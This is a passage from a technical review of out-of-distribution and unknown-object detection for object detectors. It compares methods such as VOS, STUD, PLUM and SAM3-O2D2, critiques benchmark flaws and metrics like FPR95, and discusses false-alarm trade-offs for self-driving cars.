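| VOS (trained with outliers) | 45.88 | 37.00 | 86.50 | 88.73 |
| SAFE | 23.85 | 13.95 | 92.02 | 95.28 |
| PLUM | 24.35 | 13.87 | 95.07 | 97.51 |

Without using any outliers, PLUM beats VOS by almost 9 points of AUROC on both sets and cuts its FPR95 by roughly half or more. SAFE has nearly the same FPR95 as PLUM, but later checks showed that it relies partly on differences between the datasets rather than on the objects. When the detector is trained on Pascal VOC, PLUM beats VOS by 2 points of AUROC on COCO and 9 on OpenImages.

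These figures can't be compared directly with STUD's because they come from the still-image benchmark introduced with VOS. They do suggest that STUD could have been tested against stronger baselines. STUD beat the Mahalanobis distance by 5.7 points of AUROC on COCO, but the version of the distance it was compared with used neither PLUM's layer nor its groups. A fair test would apply PLUM to both STUD's detector and the ordinary detector it started from. If the two detectors performed equally well, mining video would add little to the rejection of wrong labels. Alternatively, training with outliers may improve the backbone's features, and the two methods may work best together.

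PLUM still has clear weaknesses. For the smallest boxes on Pascal VOC, its AUROC on COCO is 84.8%, compared with 91.5% overall. In one published example, it fails to reject a zebra that the detector labelled a horse.

With Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, the full method did slightly worse on BDD100K than a common threshold, at 94.4% against 95.8%. Only 2.7% of the known detections there touch the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, so touching the border was a clue that an object was unknown. PLUM is designed not to use this clue, which seems right for a real car, since a deer is no more likely than a pedestrian to be at the edge of the picture.

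### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the network is about which known class to choose, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither is the same as being unknown, and training a network only on known classes gives no particular reason to expect them to coincide.

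In the clearest example, an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The classifier could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. The features of the two animals overlapped almost completely, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%. No distance measure can separate cats from dogs if their features don't differ.

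To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real system could never do. Even with features from one of the largest networks they tested, pre-trained on a vast collection of web images, this "oracle" fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on a difficult set of unknown classes. They call this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might find differences that it missed.

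The useful features are often present but mixed with irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given set of unknowns from known objects, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with one set made results worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the detector will encounter can't choose the right directions in advance.

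The objection also applies to training with outliers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers reduced its accuracy on known classes by more than 10 points when they appeared in an altered style or condition. STUD uses a different loss, so it may not have this side effect, but Du and colleagues didn't test for it.

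PLUM's choice of layer is a partial answer. Lee and colleagues accept that training does not push a network to keep what sets unknown objects apart, and conclude that a score should use features from before what they call the task boundary, where the layers built only for the known classes begin. In Faster R-CNN, the backbone comes before this boundary, while the feature pyramid, which combines feature maps of different resolutions, and the layers that classify each box come after it. The table shows the AUROC of PLUM's distance at different points in the network, ranked within groups and averaged over COCO and OpenImages.

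| Layer | Pascal VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 2 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 89.7 | 94.9 |
| Backbone, stage 5 (PLUM) | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 82.3 | – |
| First classification layer | 60.2 | 88.2 |
| Second classification layer | 65.0 | 86.6 |
| Class scores | 76.9 | 84.1 |

The results improve with depth up to the end of the backbone and then drop, sharply on Pascal VOC. The last few layers may therefore lose much of the information that Li and colleagues found missing. If so, a post-hoc score can avoid the loss by using earlier layers.

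But the backbone isn't independent of the known classes, because detector training usually adjusts at least part of it too. Developers also normally start from a backbone already trained to classify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which include zebras and elephants. If the benchmark's detectors began this way, their backbones had already been trained on many kinds of objects that count as unknown in the test. Repeating the experiment with a backbone trained from scratch would show how much PLUM depends on this pretraining.

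PLUM also doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant features. It weights its 2,048 features by how much they vary among known objects, but that variation doesn't reliably show which features separate a deer from a pedestrian. Mistaking the zebra for a horse is the kind of error that Li and colleagues predict. Still, an AUROC above 95% on BDD100K suggests that such methods can be useful even with an imperfect proxy.

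### Models that accept any class name

If the problem is that the network never had to learn about deer, one solution is to use a network that has learned about them. *Open-vocabulary detectors* learn from large collections of images with text. They turn the region in a box and each class name into vectors in a shared space, then choose the name whose vector is most similar to the region's. A user can add "deer" to the list of names by typing it, without retraining the detector.

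The problem remains because the user still has to think of deer when writing the prompt. According to *NEST*, these detectors find the objects that the prompt names, so they suit targets known in advance. Some versions need no prompt, but according to *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), they match each object against a fixed, built-in vocabulary.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case against relying on such models. They argue that any finite list of names is a closed set, however much the model has seen in training. They tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images. For each image, they removed the names of all its labelled objects from the list, so any name the detector assigned was wrong.

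The detectors made between 113,000 and 1.5 million such errors on 4,952 images. These totals overstate the problem because they were counted without a confidence threshold. Several come to exactly 100 or 300 boxes per image, which suggests that the detectors output as many boxes as they were allowed.

Miller and colleagues pooled these errors with the correct detections from an ordinary run with the full list. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at most 22% of the boxes kept were correct. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the boxes correct kept fewer than half of the correct detections.

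Miller and colleagues tried to help image classifiers reject unknowns by adding names of related classes from a large dictionary to the classifiers' list. Both ordinary accuracy and the ability to reject unknowns got worse, since every extra name is another chance for a wrong match.

They also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" to catch objects that fit nothing else. With 100 random words, one detector's share of correct boxes at the 95% threshold rose from 6% to 27%, while its mAP fell from 43.0% to 40.1%. Random words hardly helped other detectors. When 100 random vectors were used instead, one detector's mAP fell from 39.1% to 0.7%.

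All seven detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so their figures are weak evidence about current models. The argument doesn't depend on those figures, because a system that must choose the best match from a list of names needs some way to reject every name on it, and adding more names doesn't provide one.

### Checking a label with a second model

A large model can also check the label that an ordinary detector has assigned. This is easier because the model only has to decide whether, for example, an object labelled "pedestrian" is a pedestrian, and nobody has to guess what else it might be. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) does this with SAM 3, a 2025 model that finds and outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase.

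Suppose the detector labels one box "car" and another "cow". The system can check these labels without any training by giving SAM 3 the image and each word. It accepts the "car" label if SAM 3 also finds a car with enough confidence, in a box that overlaps the detector's box by at least 0.2. If the "cow" is really an elephant, SAM 3 should find no cow there, and the system rejects the label.

Other methods use CLIP, an older model that compares images with text. RUNA (2025) combines features of the object with features of the whole image. UNI-OOD (CVPR 2026) processes the object and its background separately, each with its own pair of image and text encoders. Both need a little training on examples of the known classes. RONIN needs no such training. It uses an image generator to repaint the object as the predicted class, then measures how much the picture changed. The FPR95 values in the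 table are from Görnhardt and colleagues.

| Method | BDD100K: COCO | BDD100K: OpenImages | Pascal VOC: COCO | Pascal VOC: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNA | 16.85 | 9.95 | 30.67 | 26.07 |
| UNI-OOD | 11.32 | 3.68 | 22.24 | 14.30 |
| RONIN | 26.03 | 23.33 | 25.36 | 18.91 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 6.56 | 16.52 |

SAM3-O2D2 is far ahead when the unknown objects come from COCO, and UNI-OOD is slightly better when they come from OpenImages. The figures for SAM3-O2D2 and RONIN come from subsets of 200 to 400 images per dataset, while those for RUNA and UNI-OOD come from their own papers, so small differences mean little.

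On the full BDD100K test, SAM3-O2D2 had an FPR95 of 5.3% on COCO and 3.3% on OpenImages. PLUM's results with the same type of detector, Deformable DETR, were 37.3% and 19.3%. The two papers may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model that can recognise many kinds of objects seems to be much better at detecting wrong labels than any distance computed from the detector's own features.

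SAM3-O2D2's false alarms are also less serious than they look, because most of them are boxes the detector had already got wrong. When the threshold is set to reject 5% of the known detections on Pascal VOC, 4.73% are rejected boxes with ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong known class or a box around empty space, and only 0.27% are real objects with the right label.

The benchmark makes the task easier in one way, because no image is supposed to contain both known and unknown objects. Görnhardt and colleagues got even better results when they dropped the overlap rule and accepted a "cow" if SAM 3 found a cow anywhere in the picture. On a street with real pedestrians, this looser check would let through a deer labelled "pedestrian". On ordinary COCO images, which mix both kinds of object, FPR95 was 16.2% with the overlap rule and 20.6% without it. The 16.2% is probably a better guide to practice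 than the 6.6% on images that keep known and unknown objects separate.

SAM 3 also makes some of the same mistakes as the detector. It confirmed that a pineapple was a potted plant, and it failed to confirm a chair that looked more like an armchair. On Pascal VOC and COCO, FPR95 was 21.7% for small objects, compared with 3.7% for large ones. This matters on a road because distant hazards look small.

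This approach also depends on training on unknown objects. It relies on SAM 3, which was trained on an enormous range of things, probably including most of the test objects. The deer is unknown to the detector but not to SAM 3, so the results don't show what happens with an object that is new to both.

### The cost of a second model

PLUM uses features that the detector computes anyway, so it needs no second pass through a network. SAM3-O2D2 adds about 0.1 seconds per frame to the detector's running time on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. RONIN takes at least 0.48 seconds. Görnhardt and colleagues don't give a running time for UNI-OOD.

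At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the delay is tolerable. Keeping up with the camera is a bigger problem, because a camera recording 30 frames per second produces three frames in that time, and a car is unlikely to carry an A100. SAM 3 can skip frames in which the detector finds nothing, and the detector found nothing in 37% to 76% of the test images of unknown objects. On a busy street, however, SAM 3 would have to run on nearly every frame.

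Processing the image takes about 63 milliseconds, regardless of the number of class names. Checking one name adds 36 milliseconds, and checking three adds 53. To limit the time, Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking at most three names per frame, choosing those with the lowest average confidence and accepting all the other boxes. This seems a poor choice for a car, because the most dangerous errors are confident ones, and this rule would leave them unchecked to save a few milliseconds.

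Computing time matters much less before the detector goes into use. A developer could run SAM 3 on the training videos, remove every proposal that it recognises as a known class, and give STUD the rest, though nobody appears to have tried this yet. SAM 3 would replace the energy filter, which discards the objects that the detector mislabels most confidently. Running SAM 3 on the 273,406 BDD100K frames in the STUD experiments would probably take less than a day on one A100, and the finished detector would not need a second model on the road.

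### Finding objects with a frozen detector

PLUM and SAM3-O2D2 judge only the boxes that the detector outputs, so neither helps if the detector misses the deer. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) use a frozen detector to find unknown objects as well. Their method, NAN-SPOT, starts from a Deformable DETR trained on the 80 COCO classes. This detector considers many possible boxes in every image and normally discards those with low confidence. NAN-SPOT looks for real objects among these low-confidence boxes.

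It uses a measure called the negative-aware norm, originally developed for image classifiers. For a feature vector $z$, this is the sum of the absolute values divided by the number of positive entries:

$$\text{NAN}(z) = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } z_i > 0}$$

The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 1, 0) both sum to 4, but the second has a larger norm. A high norm therefore means that a few features respond strongly. Zhang and colleagues found that unknown objects tend to have higher norms than background, although small fragments and boxes at the edge of the image can also have high norms.

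NAN-SPOT combines the norm with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. A small add-on model, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees), uses these to estimate the probability that the box contains any object, known or unknown. If that probability is high and the confidence in every known class is low, the system marks the box "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues trained the add-on model on about 400 images in which people had labelled both known and unknown objects, so it does learn from unknown objects. Labelling these images takes far less work than labelling a full training set. Training takes about a minute, compared with at least 140 hours on a graphics card for the competing open-world detectors.

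They also created a more thoroughly labelled test set, COCO-Open, with 1,853 unknown objects in 890 images. NAN-SPOT recalled 39.2% of the unknown objects, compared with 37.6% for PROB, the best of the retrained detectors. It gave unknown objects a known label 308 times, compared with 1,855 for PROB, and its mAP was about a point higher.

The norm contributes little. Without it, recall was still 37.4%, about the same as PROB's, so a few hundred labelled images and some simple facts about each box were enough to match the recall of a detector that took days to train. Even with the norm, the system found fewer than two in five of the unknown objects.

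## Do the standard tests measure the right thing?

Most comparisons between VOS and later methods use one benchmark, which Du and colleagues introduced with VOS. It tests one detector trained on the 20 Pascal VOC classes and another trained on ten BDD100K classes (STUD's eight plus traffic lights and traffic signs). The images of known objects are the two datasets' validation images, 4,952 for Pascal VOC and 10,000 for BDD100K. The images of unknown objects come from COCO (930 for the VOC detector and 1,880 for the BDD100K detector) and OpenImages (1,761 for both). Du and colleagues say they checked by hand that none of these images contains a known object.

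If each image contains only known or only unknown objects, the benchmark can score detections without anyone checking what each box contains. Any "car" the detector reports in an image without cars must be wrong. The benchmark therefore counts every detection in an unknown image as an unknown object, and every detection in a known image as a known one. This scoring can be wrong when an image contains both kinds of object.

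The test also has few unknown boxes. When Lee and colleagues ran an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the BDD100K version, it produced 206,339 known boxes but only 2,382 unknown ones from COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages. With 1,312 boxes, chance alone can shift FPR95 by 2 or 3 points.

### Known objects in the unknown images

Wu and colleagues searched the OpenImages set with a detector that recognises over 500 categories and found 220 objects from the known classes, in 104 of 1,852 images. By their count, these make up 12.75% of the objects detected in the Pascal VOC test and 13.77% of those in the BDD100K test. If the detector under test correctly labels a car in one of these images and the score correctly accepts it as known, the benchmark counts an error. They estimate that this inflates FPR95 by 9.85 points for VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K.

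Good scores suffer more from this than bad ones. Suppose a share $c$ of the "unknown" boxes really show known objects, and the score accepts 95% of them, as it does for other known objects. If its true FPR95 is $F$, the benchmark will report

$$0.95\,c + (1-c)\,F$$

With $c$ at 13.77%, a true score of 60% is measured as 64.8%, and a true score of 20% as 30.3%. A perfect method would still score 13.1%. The order of the methods stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink.

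SAFE and PLUM both scored just under 14% on this set, so they may have almost no room left to improve. But SAM3-O2D2, which should recognise a real car as a car, scored 3.3% with a BDD100K detector and OpenImages. Either Görnhardt and colleagues used cleaner images, or the 13.77% figure, which is based on an automatic count, is too high for the boxes in their test.

Montoya and colleagues cleaned the sets by automatically removing images with labelled known objects, then inspecting the rest by hand. They found people, parts of people, and dining tables (a VOC class) on which annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food. For the BDD100K detector, the cleaning removed 66 OpenImages images, leaving 1,695, but only 7 COCO images, leaving 1,873, so the BDD100K results on COCO are probably affected very little.

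### Unknown objects in the known images

The reverse error affects the rejection threshold. Wu and colleagues show known test images that contain camels, which are not a VOC class. Suppose the detector labels a camel "horse" but then rejects it as unfamiliar. The rejection is correct, but the benchmark counts it towards the 5% of known boxes that the system is allowed to reject. To stay within that 5%, the threshold has to be looser, which lets more unknown objects through in the other half of the test.

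Using a pre-trained model, Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.52% of the BDD100K test images and 8.69% of the Pascal VOC ones contain at least one unknown object. The share of objects matters more, because the 5% allowance applies to boxes. By their counts, 8,129 of about 194,000 objects in BDD100K (4.2%) and 746 of about 13,400 in Pascal VOC (5.6%) are unknown. If the tested detector gave all of these a known label, an ideal score would use most or all of its allowance on boxes that it should reject. The real effect, which Wu and colleagues don't measure, must be smaller because the detector boxes only some of these objects.

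Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results with unusual known objects removed, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. With a YOLO detector trained on Pascal VOC and tested on OpenImages, this lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7%, but the energy score's stayed at 93%. This correction is less convincing, because a system that rejects an unusual bird has made a real mistake. They also identify the unusual objects by their distance in feature space, so removing them favours scores that measure distance.

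### Objects that never get a box

The labelling errors make rejection methods look worse than they are. FPR95 and AUROC also do not count missed objects. To see how much this leaves out, Montoya and colleagues measured the share of images containing unknown objects in which Faster R-CNN output no box.

| Training | VOC: COCO | VOC: OpenImages | BDD100K: COCO | BDD100K: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
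| Ordinary | 35.8% | 27.4% | 45.3% | 59.2% |
| VOS | 32.6% | 24.1% | 40.4% | 53.7% |

In the worst case, FPR95 covers only about 41% of the images. An image without boxes has no wrong labels to reject, but it may still contain an object that a car needs to avoid.

Counting only the boxes a detector outputs can also distort comparisons of how well methods reject wrong labels, because retraining changes the number of boxes. Du and colleagues report that VOS increased the number of boxes on unknown objects by 25% for the BDD100K detector. Suppose the ordinary detector outputs 1,000 boxes on the COCO images. With an FPR95 of 60.1%, the energy score accepts about 600 of them. VOS would output 1,250 boxes and, with an FPR95 of 44.3%, accept about 550. The number of wrong labels accepted would fall by only 8%, even though FPR95 falls by more than a quarter.

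This calculation is rough because Du and colleagues don't say which images the 25% refers to, but it shows why a paper should report the number of accepted boxes alongside FPR95. The STUD paper doesn't report that number, so its 26-point improvement on COCO could also overstate the reduction in wrong labels.

### Near, far and farther unknowns

Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as FindMeIfYouCan, which has 7,767 images. They split the VOC detector's unknown images into "near" and "far". Near images contain objects that resemble a known class, such as a zebra (horse), a fox (dog), a leopard (cat), a laptop (television) or a bed (sofa). They call the BDD100K detector's unknown images "farther" because these were less similar to the known images than in either VOC group, as measured with the image-and-text model CLIP.

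They also used the labels of the unknown objects, which the original benchmark ignores, to measure unknown recall, as in open-world detection, and three other quantities:

- *Unknown precision* is the share of boxes marked "unknown" that really contain a labelled unknown object.
- *Unknown average precision* combines unknown precision and recall over a range of thresholds.
- *Normalised open-set error* is the share of labelled unknown objects that the system boxes and accepts as a known class.

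Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. One system boxes 20 of them, rejecting 10 as unknown and accepting 10 as known. Another boxes 60, rejecting 30 and accepting 30. If there are no other boxes, both have an FPR95 of 50%. But the first has an unknown recall of 10%, an open-set error of 10% and 80 missed objects, while the second has an unknown recall of 30%, an open-set error of 30% and 40 missed objects. Which is better depends on whether a wrong label or a missing box does more harm.

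In the FindMeIfYouCan results, the systems found near unknowns most often but also mistook them for known objects most often. FPR95 and AUROC showed no consistent trend. In image classification, by contrast, near unknowns are harder to reject.

The difference probably comes from the proposals. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to propose a box around it, but that resemblance also makes the detector more likely to label it "horse". The detector may never propose a box for a less familiar object, in which case we can't tell whether the system would have rejected it.

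The comparison with farther objects is less direct because those results come from a detector trained on different images with a different class list. Unknown precision also drops sharply for farther objects, but some of that drop may come from missing labels. If a system correctly marks an object as unknown but no annotator labelled it, the detection counts as a false alarm. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using the new measures alongside FPR95 and AUROC.

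### Which objects should count?

Ammar and colleagues point out that the open-set measures also have gaps. Unknown recall does not penalise false alarms, so a system can raise it by marking more boxes "unknown". A detector that finds every unknown object but gives each one a known label scores zero on unknown average precision, the same as a detector that finds nothing. Counting errors at one confidence threshold also does not show how the balance of errors would change at another.

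These measures need a list of objects that the detector should have found. Ammar and colleagues made one for their OpenImagesRoad benchmark, which has 228,153 road images. They grouped the classes into broad families and divided each family into known and unknown classes, 50 known and 113 unknown in all. A detector has to find objects from these families, and any box on something else counts as an error. The list leaves out parts of objects, such as clothing.

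Ammar and colleagues removed images containing furniture or other indoor objects from the test, so that only road scenes remained. This makes the task much clearer, but it also excludes some hazards, such as a sofa lying on the road.

They also separate unknown objects that appear without labels in the training images from those that never appear in them. The usual tests with Pascal VOC and COCO mix the two, because VOC photographs contain many objects from COCO's other 60 classes. OpenImagesRoad has a version that keeps all images with unknown objects out of training. STUD should be tested both ways, since it learns from unlabelled objects in its training videos.

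### Telling datasets apart instead of objects

In the VOS benchmark, the known and unknown images also come from different datasets. BDD100K images show streets through a windscreen, while COCO images include kitchens, zoos and sports fields. A score for detecting unknown objects could therefore separate the two datasets by type of picture alone, and still fail to flag a deer in an ordinary street scene.

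Lee and colleagues tested for this with boxes that should contain nothing of interest. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at random in the same image, without overlapping any detection. They then measured how well each score separated the boxes in known images from those in unknown images. The AUROC should be 50%, because there is no object to judge. The table shows how far each AUROC is from 50%, in percentage points.

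| Score | VOC: COCO | VOC: OpenImages | BDD100K: COCO | BDD100K: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

PLUM's AUROC reached 73.5% with Pascal VOC and OpenImages, but stayed within 6 points of 50%, the chance level, in the other three tests. SAFE separated the background boxes on BDD100K about as well as it separated real detections. VOS was no worse than the energy score on BDD100K, so training with its artificial outliers doesn't seem to have taught the detector to recognise the dataset.

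But the boxes may not all be empty. Lee and colleagues made sure only that the boxes didn't overlap any detection, and the detector misses many unknown objects. Some background boxes in the unknown images probably contain these missed objects and should score as unfamiliar, so part of PLUM's 73.5% may be legitimate.

In their other check, they replaced the known objects detected in VOC images with detections of the same classes in COCO images, keeping only boxes with the right label. The unknown objects still came from COCO. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, from about 79% to roughly the level of guessing. PLUM's changed by 0.6 points, the energy score's by 1.2 and VOS's by 0.1.

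### VOS with known and unknown objects from COCO

An earlier experiment gave a very different result for VOS. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) also took both groups from COCO, using its 20 VOC classes as known and the other 60 as unknown. The detector was still trained on Pascal VOC. The last row of the table shows a small add-on network that they trained on labelled examples of known and unknown objects.

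| Method | FPR95: known from VOC | FPR95: known from COCO | AUROC: known from VOC | AUROC: known from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.32 | 81.62 | 78.47 | 74.12 |
| Energy score | 64.30 | 70.14 | 77.60 | 75.97 |
| VOS | 49.11 | 81.70 | 87.54 | 74.44 |
| Network trained on real unknowns | 22.96 | 44.78 | 95.22 | 88.96 |

VOS loses its entire advantage in the table, although Lee and colleagues say the advantage "largely disappears". VOS goes from 15 points better than the energy score on FPR95 to almost 12 points worse, and its AUROC is also slightly lower.

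The add-on network's FPR95 nearly doubled as well, even though it had learned from real unknown objects. This suggests that the usual test is easier partly because the datasets differ. But the change also makes the known objects less familiar to the detector, which learned them from VOC photographs. A worse score could mean that a method had relied on differences between the datasets, or that it performs poorly on familiar classes in new surroundings, which would matter just as much on a road.

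It isn't clear why VOS lost 13 points of AUROC in this experiment and almost nothing in the one by Lee and colleagues. The reason may be that Lee and colleagues kept only correctly labelled boxes, while Caldarella and colleagues mention no such filter. COCO scenes are often crowded, so a VOC detector may draw many poor boxes there, and VOS may treat those as unknown. The unknown objects may also differ, since Lee and colleagues used images without any known objects, while ordinary COCO pictures often show known and unknown objects together, such as a person holding a tennis racket.

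The comparison with the energy score may also be uneven. Caldarella and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.6% for the energy score on the usual test, while Lee and colleagues got 83.6% with the detector released for the VOS benchmark. A weaker starting detector would exaggerate VOS's original lead, but it can't explain why VOS dropped so far. There is fairly strong evidence that VOS does badly on known objects from COCO, but only weak evidence that it had been recognising the dataset.

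Caldarella and colleagues propose collecting labels where the detector is used. People confirm or correct its decisions about which objects are known, and the add-on network trains on their answers. Over five training sessions, the better of two versions lowered FPR95 from 40.4% to 25.0% on unknown classes it had never trained on. The known and unknown test objects both came from COCO, so this improvement can't come from telling two datasets apart.

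### STUD's own test sets

None of these audits covers STUD's tests. Wu and colleagues examined the image sets from the VOS benchmark, as did Montoya and colleagues, and the 16.52% figure comes from BDD100K still images. STUD takes its known objects from video frames and its unknown objects from nuImages and separate selections of COCO images. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Caldarella and colleagues tested STUD.

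The COCO set for STUD's BDD100K detector probably contains largely the same images as the audited set, so few of them are likely to contain known objects. It has 1,914 images, compared with 1,880 in the VOS benchmark, and the small difference may arise because STUD's known classes don't include traffic lights and signs. The COCO set for YouTube-VIS has 28,922 images, probably too many to inspect one by one. Du and colleagues say only that they carefully removed overlaps.

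nuImages is a bigger concern, because it's hard to find a street photograph without a distant car or pedestrian. If annotators missed some of these, every method's FPR95 on nuImages is too high. STUD's was 77.6% with the BDD100K detector, compared with 52.2% on COCO. By the earlier formula, known objects would have to account for about 59% of the nuImages boxes to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, but no published audit has counted them.

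Another explanation is that COCO is too easy for this detector because its scenes look so different from driving footage. nuImages removes most of that difference, though the cameras still differ. With the BDD100K detector, all nine methods in the ResNet-50 comparison had a higher FPR95 on nuImages than on COCO, as expected if COCO is too easy. The energy score's 13.7-point departure on background boxes is also consistent with this explanation.

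The YouTube-VIS results fit less well. That detector's training videos look more like COCO, so nuImages should be easier for it. STUD's FPR95 was 3 points lower (better) on nuImages, but its AUROC was also 4 points lower (worse). The unknown objects in nuImages may be harder to recognise because they are small or look like parts of vehicles.

STUD's training probably didn't teach it to recognise datasets, because the known objects and the mined outliers come from the same videos. But the energy score can still respond to unfamiliar scenery in the test, as the background boxes show. If that makes COCO too easy, the nuImages results are a better guide to performance on the road, though they are too pessimistic if nuImages contains many known objects. Checking the boxes that the detector outputs on the 2,100 nuImages images could settle this.

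Using video also creates a problem with the known objects. The BDD100K frames come from only 200 videos, so if the detector mistakes a billboard for a truck, the same billboard may be counted as a "known" object in dozens of frames. A few such objects could make up much of the 5% of "known" objects that the test allows the detector to reject. The standard deviations over STUD's three runs don't reflect this, because every run used the same test videos.

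A developer could build a better test by removing one class, such as motorcycles, from BDD100K's training labels and treating it as unknown. The labels in the test videos would show which motorcycles the detector rejected, gave a known label or missed. Known and unknown objects would share the same streets and cameras, so the detector couldn't tell them apart by recognising which dataset an image came from. Training once with the frames that contain motorcycles and once without them would also show whether STUD's mining helps only with objects that appear in its training videos.

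## What can still go wrong once the safeguard is in place?

FPR95 doesn't tell a developer how many of the filter's alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common unknown objects are.

When unknown objects are rare, most of the filter's alarms can be false. Suppose a car's detector outputs 1,000 boxes on known objects and 20 on unknown ones, which takes about three seconds of video at ten known objects per frame and 30 frames per second. A threshold that keeps 95% of the known detections rejects the other 50, which are false alarms. At that threshold, the BDD100K detector that Du and colleagues trained with STUD accepted 77.57% of unknown detections on nuImages as known (its FPR95), so it would catch 4 or 5 of the 20. About 8% of the alarms would be right. With the COCO result, an FPR95 of 52.18%, the filter would catch 9 or 10, and 16% of the alarms would be right.

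| Unknown detections per 1,000 known ones | nuImages: unknowns caught | nuImages: alarms that are right | COCO: unknowns caught | COCO: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 8% | 9.6 | 16% |
| 100 | 22 | 31% | 48 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 224 | 82% | 478 | 91% |

Every row has 50 false alarms, so the rarer unknown objects are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. The true rate of unknown objects on a road is uncertain and surely varies from street to street. Wu and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the objects in the BDD100K test images are unknown, but the detector doesn't draw a box around all of them, so 20 per 1,000 is at least plausible.

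Catching more unknown objects at the same threshold helps only up to a point. A filter that caught all 20 would still reject 50 known objects, so only 29% of its alarms would be right. A developer would need a score that works at a much more permissive threshold. For example, if a score kept 99.9% of known objects and still caught 10 of the 20 unknown ones, 10 of its 11 alarms would be right. FPR95 doesn't measure how a score performs at that threshold.

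These figures slightly overstate the problem. The detector will have misplaced or mislabelled some of the 50 rejected boxes anyway, and the alarms come in clusters, since one odd-looking parked van can trigger dozens in a row. But a car that braked for every cluster would still be unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for the drivers behind it.

Engineers who worry about false alarms may therefore weaken the response. In a 2026 report on two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says Ford designed the Mustang Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford was concerned that the sensors would mistake signs or overpasses for stopped vehicles and that sudden braking would affect the traffic behind.

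In one of the crashes, in San Antonio in February 2024, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor the car had braked. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such a system to be confident enough to react in those conditions. The crash isn't evidence about how well detectors recognise unknown objects, because a stopped Honda is a known one. But it does show that a system designed to avoid false alarms can fail to brake for a real obstacle.

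### Unusual people and unfamiliar streets

The 5% of known objects that a filter rejects tend to be the unusual members of each class, such as a person in a wheelchair, a cyclist with a trailer or a pedestrian carrying a ladder, because the filter's score measures unfamiliarity. Lee and colleagues found a similar imbalance for box size, where more than a third of the known objects in one size group were rejected.

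An overall false-alarm rate can easily hide a much higher rate for one group. If 20 of the 1,000 known detections show people who look unusual to the detector, the filter could reject 10 of them and 40 of the other 980 and still stay within its limit of 50. Detections of unusual people would then lose their labels about twelve times as often as the rest. A developer can detect this only by measuring false alarms separately for such groups, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

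The share of known objects that the detector wrongly rejects may not stay at 5% in a new place. Researchers calculate FPR95 by setting the threshold on the same known objects they test on, so exactly 95% pass. A developer has to set the threshold in advance, and it may not fit when the car drives in another city, in winter or with a different camera. Du and colleagues didn't test STUD with a threshold set in advance and then used in new conditions.

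A shift in energies could make the filter reject many more known objects. Suppose the energies of known objects follow a bell curve. A threshold that rejects 5% of them then lies 1.64 standard deviations above their average. If driving at night raises every energy by one standard deviation, the filter rejects 26% of known objects. If the energies of unknown objects have the same spread and shift by the same amount, the filter in the nuImages example catches 12 of the 20 unknown detections instead of 4 or 5. But it also rejects about 260 known objects, so only 4% of its rejections are correct.

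A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If all energies fall by one standard deviation, the filter rejects only 4 of the 1,000 known objects and catches fewer than one of the 20 unknown ones. Passengers would have a smooth ride with hardly any alarms, even though the safeguard had almost stopped working.

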